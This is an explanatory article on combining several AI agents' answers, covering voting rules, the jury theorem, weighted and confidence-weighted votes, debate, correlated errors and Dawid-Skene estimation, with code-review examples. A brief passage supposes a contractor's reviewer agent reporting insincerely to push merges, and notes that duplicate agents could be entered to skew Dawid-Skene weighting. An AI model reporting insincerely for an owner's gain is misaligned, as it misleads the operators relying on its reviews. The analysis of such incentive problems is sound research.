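# Markets, voting rules and other procedures for combining the outputs of several AI agents

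## The problem of combining several AI agents' outputs

When several AI systems give different answers to the same question, whoever runs them needs a procedure for combining those answers into one. The candidates are voting rules, formulas that merge probabilities, betting markets, and payment schemes that reward truthful answers. Most of these procedures are older than the AI systems.

Code review is one example. Someone proposes a change to a company's software as a pull request, a bundle of edits that must be reviewed and approved before it enters the shared code. AI tools already do part of the reviewing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot code review among those in industrial use. Suppose a company has three AI reviewers check a pull request that alters its login code. Two recommend merging it, and the third recommends rejecting it,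 reporting that the change lets expired passwords through. The company must either merge the change or reject it, so it needs a way to turn the three recommendations into one decision.

A majority vote would accept the change, but a rule that lets any objection block the merge would reject it. The company could also pass all three reviews to another AI system and let it decide, which is roughly how a design called MARS (Multi-Agent Review Systems) works. As *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes it, three reviewers work in parallel without exchanging messages. Each returns a verdict of accept or reject, a confidence score and a written justification, and a reviewer that rejects must also identify the error. A "meta-reviewer" then reads the reviews alongside the proposed solution and decides. If it rejects the solution, the author revises it and a new round begins, with a maximum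 of two rounds.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a different kind of system. A team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms, ranks the rest by severity and posts a single overview comment, with further comments on specific lines. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of issue. A vote among these agents would be pointless because, if only one has looked for security holes, the silence of the others is no evidence that the login code is safe. Voting makes sense only where the agents have answered the same question. The system leaves the final decision to a person.

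### Agents, profiles and rules

An *agent* here is one AI system, or one run of a system, that submits its own answer to a question, so a single model that answers a question five times counts as five agents. Each agent submits a report, and the list of all the reports is the *profile*. In the login case the profile is (accept, accept, reject). An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into one collective output.

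The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the definition mathematically. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three votes, each +1 to accept or −1 to reject, majority rule accepts the change when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is above zero, rejects it when the sum is below zero and declares a tie at zero. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a number before adding. If the reviewer that objected has a weight of 3 and the other two have weights of 1, the sum in the login case is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the change fails, although the same votes passed it under majority rule. A dictatorship, in the technical sense, copies the vote of one agent fixed in advance.

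A rule can be written as a table that gives an outcome for every possible profile. Three reviewers with two options each can produce 2³ = 8 profiles. If the company allows three outcomes (accept, reject, tie), it has 3⁸ = 6,561 tables to choose from. Most of them are absurd, such as the one that merges exactly those changes that a majority rejects. Still, "combine the answers" is too vague to determine which table to use, and the company needs reasons for the one it picks. The meta-reviewer in MARS fits the definition of a rule a little loosely, because its procedure is fixed but a language model's output can vary, so identical reviews might lead to different decisions.

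A *sincere report* states what the agent believes or prefers, regardless of how the report affects the result. A sincere report can still be wrong. For example, the reviewer that objected to the login change may be sincere but mistaken. The definition doesn't require settling whether language models have beliefs, because for most purposes it is enough to compare the agent's report with the answer the same agent would give if its answer could not affect the outcome.

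### What the agents submit

The form of the reports narrows the choice of procedure before any other consideration comes in.

| Form of report | Example from code review | Procedures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Accept" or "reject"; one suspected cause of a crash out of four | Majority vote; plurality |
| Ranking | Three alternative fixes, from best to worst | Ranked voting rules |
| Linked yes/no judgements | "This function can receive an empty list"; "an empty list crashes it"; "this function can crash" | Judgement aggregation |
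| Probability | A 15% chance that the change breaks the login page | Opinion pools; prediction markets |
| Free text | A written review, or a rewritten piece of code | Selection by tests or by a judge; merging of findings; a vote on answers extracted from the text |

*Plurality* picks the answer with the most votes, even if fewer than half the agents chose it. *Judgement aggregation* rules combine agents' answers to logically linked questions, and the collective answers should be as consistent with one another as each agent's own are. An *opinion pool* is a formula that merges several probability estimates into one. The simplest is the average, which turns estimates of 10%, 20% and 60% into a pooled estimate of 30%. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. In a *prediction market*, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can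 serve as a probability.

Payment schemes differ from everything in the table because they give agents a reason to report sincerely and leave the combining to another procedure. This incentive matters most for questions without an answer key, where nobody can pay an agent for being right.

The table omits approvals (lists of all the options a voter finds acceptable) and grades, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, include among the objects that researchers have learned to aggregate. Grades are common in code review. For example, the four review agents in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) attach a severity level to every comment, along with the file, the line, the issue and its impact. Grades carry more information than a bare verdict, but according to the Stanford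 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are worth combining only if they mean the same thing to every grader. If one agent marks as "critical" what another would mark as "minor", the average of their grades has no clear meaning.

An operator can convert a detailed report into a simpler one, but each conversion loses information. A cut-off turns a probability into a label, the top entry of a ranking is already a label, and free text often contains one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats each agent's output as a reasoning trace plus a final answer, and a majority vote counts only the final answers. An agent that puts the chance of a safe merge at 51% casts the same vote as one that puts it at 99%, and nobody can recover the difference from the votes alone.

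The operator has to decide what to ask the agents for before deciding how to combine their replies. Conitzer and colleagues, who write about feedback from people, suggest that a good format should be natural to give, informative, and usable by the system that receives it. Open comments are natural to give and informative, but hard for the system to use. The same trade-off seems to hold for AI reviewers, whose written objections may contain the most useful information in all the replies but are also the hardest part to combine.

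### Correct answers and conflicting interests

Reviewers may disagree about whether a login change lets expired passwords through, but somebody could settle that question of fact by running the code. Running the code can't settle whether the company should accept slower pages in exchange for simpler code, because two teams can know everything about the change and still want different things.

Voting can be used to answer a question of fact or to settle a conflict of interests, and a vote means something different in each case. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) sets out the view that suits questions of fact, in which there is a correct outcome, each vote is a noisy perception of it, and the rule should choose the outcome most likely to have produced the votes. In a conflict of interests, there is no correct outcome to recover. Each vote expresses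 what a party wants, and the rule has to find a compromise that the parties can accept. *Fair Agents* (2026) applies voting theory for this second purpose to AI personalisation systems with several stakeholders, because of the limits of letting agents negotiate in ordinary language.

A rule that is good at finding facts can be bad at settling conflicts of interest, as the choice of weights in a weighted majority shows. Suppose three agents vote on behalf of three teams on whether to merge a change that would create five hours of work for the payments team and save each of the other teams one hour. A simple majority merges it, two to one, and the company loses three hours overall. If each team's vote is weighted in proportion to what the team stands to gain or lose, the payments team outvotes the others by five to two and the change is rejected. That result is defensible for a conflict of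 interest, at least if the aim is the greatest total benefit.

If the same three agents vote on whether the change contains a bug, the weights should reflect each agent's reliability. The payments team still has the most to lose, but this has no bearing on how well its agent reads code. Weights based on stakes would therefore give control over a question of fact to an agent that may be the worst judge of it. Using the reliability weights in the dispute over working hours, however, would shut out a team merely because its agent is poor at spotting bugs.

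The merit of other features of a rule also depends on whether the agents' interests conflict. Dropping an estimate that lies far from all the rest can be a sensible precaution against a malfunctioning agent, but when interests conflict, it removes whoever has unusual interests. A company might also require two thirds of the votes before it merges anything, because a bad merge does more harm than a delay. Courts presume innocence for a similar reason. But if two teams want opposite things, that threshold favours the team that prefers the status quo.

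Real reviews mix the two. "Reject" might mean that the agent found a fault, or that it judged the design not worth the trouble. An organisation that wants good grounds for choosing a rule would do well to ask about these separately.

### Who runs the agents

Where the agents come from also matters. The easiest group to assemble is a set of repeated samples from one model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so several runs on the same pull request can yield different reviews. The arguments for counting votes assume independence, which means, roughly, that one agent's mistake on a question makes another agent's mistake on that question no more likely. But runs of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. Qiu and Gill use this to explain why a model that criticises its own code struggles to catch what it missed when writing it.

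An operator can instead use a group of different models, perhaps from different companies. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, calls such a group heterogeneous and a group of identical agents homogeneous. Variety should help, but *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives three reasons why agents' errors may be correlated: shared pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on large amounts of text), the influence of the prompt, and interaction between the agents. Using models from different companies is not guaranteed to remove any of these causes. Different developers use much of the same public text, one operator may well write the same prompt for every model, and an early mistake can spread if the agents read each other's reviews before they report.

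In both of these groups honesty is the smaller worry. One operator runs all the agents and wants the right answer from each.

When agents act for different owners, an owner may profit from having its agent report insincerely. Suppose an outside contractor supplies one of a company's three reviewer agents, and the company pays the contractor for each merged change. The contractor gains from "accept" and can instruct its agent to favor it. A rule that works well on sincere reports may therefore reward insincere ones. The same problem can arise with agents that represent individual people. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) cites a proposal to train language-model agents as digital proxies for people's preferences. Agents with different owners are also not necessarily independent, since two owners may rent the same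 model.

### Where the procedures come from

The mathematical study of voting began in eighteenth-century France. In a 1785 essay, the Marquis de Condorcet examined when a majority of jurors is likely to be right, which is the subject of his jury theorem. He also found that majority preferences can be circular, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a rival voting method based on points. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow took a more general approach by listing conditions that a reasonable rule for combining rankings should meet and asking which rules meet all of them. Social choice theory grew out of this work. The study of markets as a way to combine information began separately. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge that no single person holds. In the early 2000s the economist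 Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that is always available to trade, so that even a market with very few participants can produce a price.

Builders of AI systems have so far borrowed little of this. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together. In the most common arrangement, one agent made the decision, under a title such as "leader", "judge" or "commander". In social choice theory, this is a dictatorship, even if the other agents advise. The systems that held votes all used plurality, a category in which the survey includes absolute majority and unanimity. One other system added up numerical benefits instead.

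Later descriptions are similar. Tillmann's review, which covers papers up to February 2025, finds that most systems rely on majority voting, a judge or consensus. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes voting, "particularly majority voting", and debate as the common methods. Tillmann notes that papers do not always seem to mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting", so readers sometimes have to check whether all the agents agreed or only most of them.

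## Majority vote and the Condorcet jury theorem

The main argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

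### The theorem and its premises

The theorem assumes that there are exactly two options, that every agent has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, that the votes are independent, and that every agent votes sincerely. Agents with the same training data often violate independence, and sincere voting is a safe assumption only while no agent has anything to gain from the result.

With an odd number n of agents there are no ties, and the majority is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 agents are right. The probability of that is

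P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of agents that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. If code reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, the majority of nine 90.1%, and the majority of twenty-five 98.3%. Accuracy improves because a majority of nine is wrong only when at least five reviewers make the same mistake.

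By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. Nine agents that are each right 40% of the time give a majority that is right only 26.7% of the time. In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) state that if AI classifiers each do worse than guessing, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

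Agents that are barely better than a coin flip need a very large group to reach a reliable majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) show in *Debate or Vote* that the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). Guaranteeing a 95% success rate with this bound takes 38 agents at 70% accuracy but about 15,000 at 51%. The bound overstates the number needed, since the exact formula already gives 90.1% for nine agents at 70%, but the required number does grow quickly as p nears one half.

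### More than two options

Suppose the agents must name the cause of a crash from four suspects. Plurality can now succeed even if each agent is usually wrong, as long as the wrong votes are split among the false suspects. If each agent picks the true cause with probability 40% and each of the other three with probability 20%, nine agents find the true cause about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong votes go to one false suspect instead, the figure drops back to 26.7%.

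Lefort and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for many options, assuming that agents beat random guessing and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Beating random guessing isn't enough by itself. With four possible causes, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If each agent picks the true cause 30% of the time but the same wrong cause 45% of the time, a large group of them will almost always choose that wrong cause.

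Choi and colleagues assume only that the correct answer is the single most likely one. If Δ is its lead in probability over the runner-up, K is the number of options and n is the number of agents, then plurality voting succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(Δ/√K − 1/√n)²) once n exceeds K/Δ². In the crash example, Δ is 0.2 and K is 4, so the guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. For a group of five or nine, an operator has to calculate or measure the success rate.

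### Repeated samples from one model

The best-known use of plurality with language models is *self-consistency*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The operator samples several chains of thought (written reasoning that ends in an answer) from one model and keeps the most common final answer. In an early result given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

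For any one question, separate samples from one model are independent draws from the same distribution of answers. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer. On the model's blind spots, the questions where that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

An operator therefore can't use a model's benchmark score as p in the formula. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the rest, so a single sample scores 65% on average. The formula would predict 82.8% for nine votes at 65% accuracy, but the true figure is 63.3%, slightly worse than one sample. Voting raises accuracy on the easy half from 90% to 99.9% but lowers it on the hard half from 40% to 26.7%.

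Real models show the same pattern on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A majority vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a model that gets a question right one time in ten can lose at most ten points on it, while the largest gains on single questions were 66 and 70 points.

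Agreement among the samples did not reliably separate the good cases from the bad here. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna also tried a shortcut that stops after eight samples if at least six agree and otherwise draws all 64. It saved roughly a third of the samples and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Those were small models that don't reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled two Qwen3 models eight times per question with such reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which makes them harder to outvote. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 37.9% of the time with reasoning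 off and 50.9% with it on. But reasoning also made errors less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

The two effects roughly cancel. Across the eight models that Althoubi tested on MATH-500, eight votes removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the model reasoned first. This raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with.

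*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise reports that with modern models the gains level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts. This contradicts the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always rises with the number of samples. The 2025 paper attributes the decline to noise added to problems the model had already solved, though accuracy would also fall if the votes converged on a wrong answer. It recommends using self-consistency only for difficult problems. Bahuguna's results complicate this advice, because a model's most frequent answer is most likely to be wrong on difficult problems.

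### Agents of unequal accuracy

An operator that mixes models from several companies can't assume they are equally accurate. Suppose three independent agents have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The probability that all three are right is 0.324, that the best agent and exactly one other are right is 0.432, and that only the two weaker agents are right is 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so the operator would do better to use the 90% agent alone.

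Weights can repair this. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with the optimal rule for two options. Suppose a code change is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone reviews it. A vote of "safe" from an agent with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if the change is safe as if it is unsafe, and a vote of "unsafe" shifts the odds by the same factor the other way. If the agents are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule is to accept when

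w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > 0, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and each vote vᵢ is +1 for "safe" or −1 for "unsafe". This picks the likelier option for every possible profile, so no other rule can have a lower error rate. An agent at 50% gets a weight of zero. One at 40% gets a negative weight, which means that the operator should count its vote for the opposite side.

If most changes are safe, the operator should also add the logarithm of the prior odds to the sum. At odds of 19 to 1 in favour of safety, even a rejection from an agent that is right 90% of the time leaves the change about twice as likely to be safe as unsafe.

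With natural logarithms, the 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% agent has a weight of 0.41. It would take six 60% agents, all in agreement, to outvote the 90% agent. This group has only two, so it always copies the 90% agent and scores 90%. The weights keep the weaker agents from lowering the group's accuracy, but the group is still no better than its best member.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that a weighted group is more accurate than its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. For example, three agents with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70% score 82.6% as a group. The paper also shows that agents with equal accuracies get equal weights. Plain majority is therefore already the best way to count independent votes from repeated samples of one model.

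Lefort and colleagues had language models, including GPT-4 and smaller models, vote by majority on the tone of financial news. They found only marginal gains and concluded that the models' judgements weren't independent. That may be true, but unequal accuracy could also explain the result, because a vote can fail to beat its best member even with perfect independence, as in the 90/60/60 example.

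With K options the weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). An agent that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight on a two-way question and a positive one on a four-way question, where 40% is well above chance.

These formulas assume that the operator knows each agent's accuracy. In practice somebody has to measure it on questions with known answers, and a short test can mislead badly. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of scoring ten out of ten. Its estimated accuracy is then 100%, which gives it infinite weight, so it alone decides the group's answer. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. This weight stays finite, but it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding agent.

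When there is no answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate the agents' accuracies from how often they agree with one another. They report better results than majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal-health dataset.

### Weighting by confidence

A fixed weight treats an agent as equally reliable on every question. It would be better to give the agent more weight when it is more confident, provided that it is also more likely to be correct in those cases.

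Suppose one agent claims 99% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time. The log-odds rule gives it a weight of 4.6 instead of the 0.85 its accuracy justifies, so it can outvote five agents that correctly report 70% confidence. Overconfidence does no harm if it inflates every agent's log-odds by the same factor, because the sign of the weighted sum stays the same. Uneven overconfidence can change the result, and reasoning models may well have it. Althoubi cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that written-out reasoning raises a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

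Althoubi also tested confidence weights directly, using seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, when the model assigned a higher probability to the words of its answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

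Bahuguna's measurements suggest why such weights make so little difference. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically favored their own answer over the next option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across the whole benchmark, correct answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones, so the odds were of some use for comparing answers to different questions. But a vote compares samples for the same question, and there the odds didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

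Both studies used signals computed from the model's output, such as word probabilities, rather than a percentage the model states when asked, so they are less direct evidence against stated confidence. Althoubi does cite a 2026 paper by Kumaran, according to which reported confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than its correctness. An operator who wants to use stated confidence should first check each agent's confidence against known answers.

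### Voting against debate

Many systems let agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the vote, a procedure called multi-agent debate. Choi and colleagues asked how much of its benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They tested three forms of debate on seven benchmarks, using groups of five agents that all ran the same model. In the decentralised form, every agent sees every other agent's answer; in the sparse form, each sees only some of them; and in the centralised form, one agent merges the answers into a new one each round. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds. They compared the results with a plurality vote on the agents' first answers, without debate.

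With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% across the benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best debate setting and 72.1% for a single agent. Centralised debate did worst, at 65.5% after two rounds. With Llama3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best debate setting and 62.0% for a single agent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Decentralised debate, two rounds | Vote without debate |
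|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Choosing the better AI reply (HH-RLHF) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

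Voting wins on only two of the seven benchmarks, and its average advantage disappears without arithmetic, where voting scores 73.2% and this form of debate 73.4%. Llama's results are stronger evidence for voting, which still leads by about two points without arithmetic. Overall, the table supports Choi and colleagues' weaker claim, that debate adds little to a vote, more strongly than the claim that voting is superior.

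To explain the results, they model an agent's belief as something like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one. Each draws an answer from its own urn, so each is right with probability 60%. Every agent then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five new balls are correct, so the expected share of correct balls is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 60%, the same as before. This makes the share a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, debates that lead an agent towards the truth are balanced on average by debates that lead it away.

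The result concerns a single agent's belief, but the operator cares about the final vote, which gets slightly worse in the urn example. A majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% of the time afterwards, when all five hold identical urns whose contents depend on the luck of the first draw.

The proof requires each agent's belief in the correct answer to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, each seeing only two neighbours, may not. The assumption that agents merely count their peers' answers is more contestable. An agent that could recognise a good argument would move towards the truth more often than away from it, so its belief would no longer be a martingale.

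The measurements only partly fit the model. The average accuracy of the Qwen agents stayed close to 80% through five rounds on the medical questions, as expected of a martingale, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The model also doesn't explain why debate scored below a single agent on arithmetic, since a neutral process shouldn't make answers worse.

Choi and colleagues report several exceptions. When they gave the agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2% on the medical questions, against 82.4% for voting. Debate also beat voting easily when they fixed any correct answer in place as soon as an agent gave it, but this requires knowing the correct answer. Two practical variants, which pull agents towards the previous round's majority, brought the Qwen average to about 76%, still just short of a plain vote.

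The results also depended on how the researchers extracted answers from the agents' text. With Choi and colleagues' method, voting beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%, but with a method from earlier work, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of the reported benefits of debate may therefore come from answers being easier to extract.

Later papers mostly accept the martingale result but question its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat the initial majority under different assumptions about how agents learn from one another. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), more varied first answers raise the chance of success from the outset, and sharing confidence moves beliefs towards the truth if confidence correlates with correctness. Althoubi's results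 suggest that this condition is hard to meet. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models to criticise what they read in a debate, so that their revisions favour correct answers.

Experimental gains have been modest so far. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% on GPQA for a debate that ends in a weighted vote, compared with 52.53% for a simple vote of independent agents. If the test used the 198 Diamond questions, as the percentages suggest, the difference is three questions.

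*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports the most direct counterexample, in which debate persistently outperformed voting with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In further tests with slightly altered copies of one model, debate helped most where the agents' initial answers often included a correct one that the vote missed, though even there it failed to pick out many of the correct answers. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and there is little evidence from larger ones. Choi and colleagues tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, and debate beat voting only on the common-sense one, by less than a percentage point.

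## Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

A vote corrects an agent's mistake only if enough of the other agents avoid it. The gain from voting therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong on the same questions, which an operator can measure using questions with known answers.

The *error correlation* between two agents, r, is the Pearson correlation between their errors, with each question scored 1 if the agent gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For example, if two code reviewers each misjudge 30% of changes and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same change 9% of the time. If both misjudge the same change 17.4% of the time, their error correlation is (0.174 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4.

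### Counting effective votes

Take k agents with the same error rate, so that each list has the same variance σ², and let every pair have correlation r. If r is zero, the share of agents that err on a question has variance σ²/k. This variance shrinks as the group grows, which is why a large independent group rarely has an unlucky majority. Correlation adds a covariance of rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

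(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²)/k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance. Setting σ²/n equal to the expression above gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from a thousand interviews on ten streets than from a thousand spread over the country. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the nine models counted as 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, here 2.56, so adding more models with the same correlation would never make the panel equivalent to three independent ones.

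The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. In this panel the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, but a second method that drops the assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16.

The effective number of votes measures redundancy, but it can't predict how often a majority will be right. It leaves out how accurate the agents are and which wrong answers they give. Two agents that make the same mistake on a question do more harm to a plurality vote than two that make different mistakes. The effective number is also calculated only from pairs of agents, so it can miss how errors cluster across the whole group, which affects how often the majority is right.

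Two groups of nine agents show how much the clustering matters. In both groups, each agent is right 65% of the time and the error correlation is 0.275, which gives 2.8 effective votes. In the first group, every agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, like the model in the earlier example. The majority is right 63.3% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. In the second group, all nine agents copy a single answer on 27.5% of the questions and err independently on the others, and the majority is right 77.9% of the time.

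### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and says whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI and SNLI datasets use these three labels, while in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counts as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these datasets and 1,000 from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two AI replies.

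| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

To get the prediction in the last row, Kohli measured how often each judge mistakes each label for each other label, then simulated judges that make these mistakes at the same rates but vote independently. For the inference datasets, Kohli measured the rates separately for items with high, medium and low human agreement. On MNLI the real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the simulated one, and grouping the items by difficulty in this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so items that are easy for people but hard for language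 models count here as correlation.

The judges' errors clustered in the MNLI results. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. If equally accurate judges made independent errors, about one unanimous verdict in five thousand would be wrong.

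The best single judge equalled the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. But an operator has to know which judge is best, and this varied by task. Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so an operator who couldn't compare them would gain 4.5 points on average by taking a vote instead of picking a judge at random.

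Any panel would have some of this redundancy, even one made up of people. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred human labels on each item. The draws for any given item are independent, but the ten labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes because people also find some items harder than others. The language models lost many more votes than the simulated human panels did.

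### Dawid-Skene and other ways of weighting the votes

A plain majority vote ignores differences between the judges, so some of the shortfall might come from the voting rule. One alternative Kohli tried was *Dawid-Skene estimation*, a method published in 1979 for estimating how reliable observers are without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and tabulates how often each judge reports each label for each provisional answer. These tables show how strongly a judge's label supports each answer. For example, "contradiction" is weak evidence from a judge who reports it at the slightest tension between two sentences. The method uses the tables to recompute the probability of each answer to each item, rebuilds the tables from those probabilities, and repeats until the values stabilize.

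The calculation treats the judges as independent once the correct answer is given. Suppose three of five judges are copies of one another with 60% accuracy on yes/no questions, and the other two are independent with 80% accuracy. The copies always form the majority, so the provisional truth is whatever they report, and they appear to be 100% accurate. Each of the better judges appears to be right only 56% of the time, which is how often it agrees with the copies. Further rounds can't undo the mistake. Someone could exploit the same weakness by entering copies of an agent on purpose.

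Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than a plain majority. On AlphaNLI it reached 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy changed the results by at most 0.2 points. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli excludes this method as unstable and reports that established methods close at most 11% of the gap.

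The results do not fully support Kohli's conclusion that the correlation between judges is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can get around it. Copying the best judge is also an aggregation rule, and on SNLI it closes (84.2 − 77.7)/(91.7 − 77.7) = 46% of the gap. It needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, but so does weighting by accuracy. The weights in the experiment also differed little. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy could rarely change a result.

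### Are human majorities a fair standard?

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. In the MNLI sample, at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items. When annotators split 45 to 40 between two labels, both may be reasonable, so it is questionable to count the less popular one as an error.

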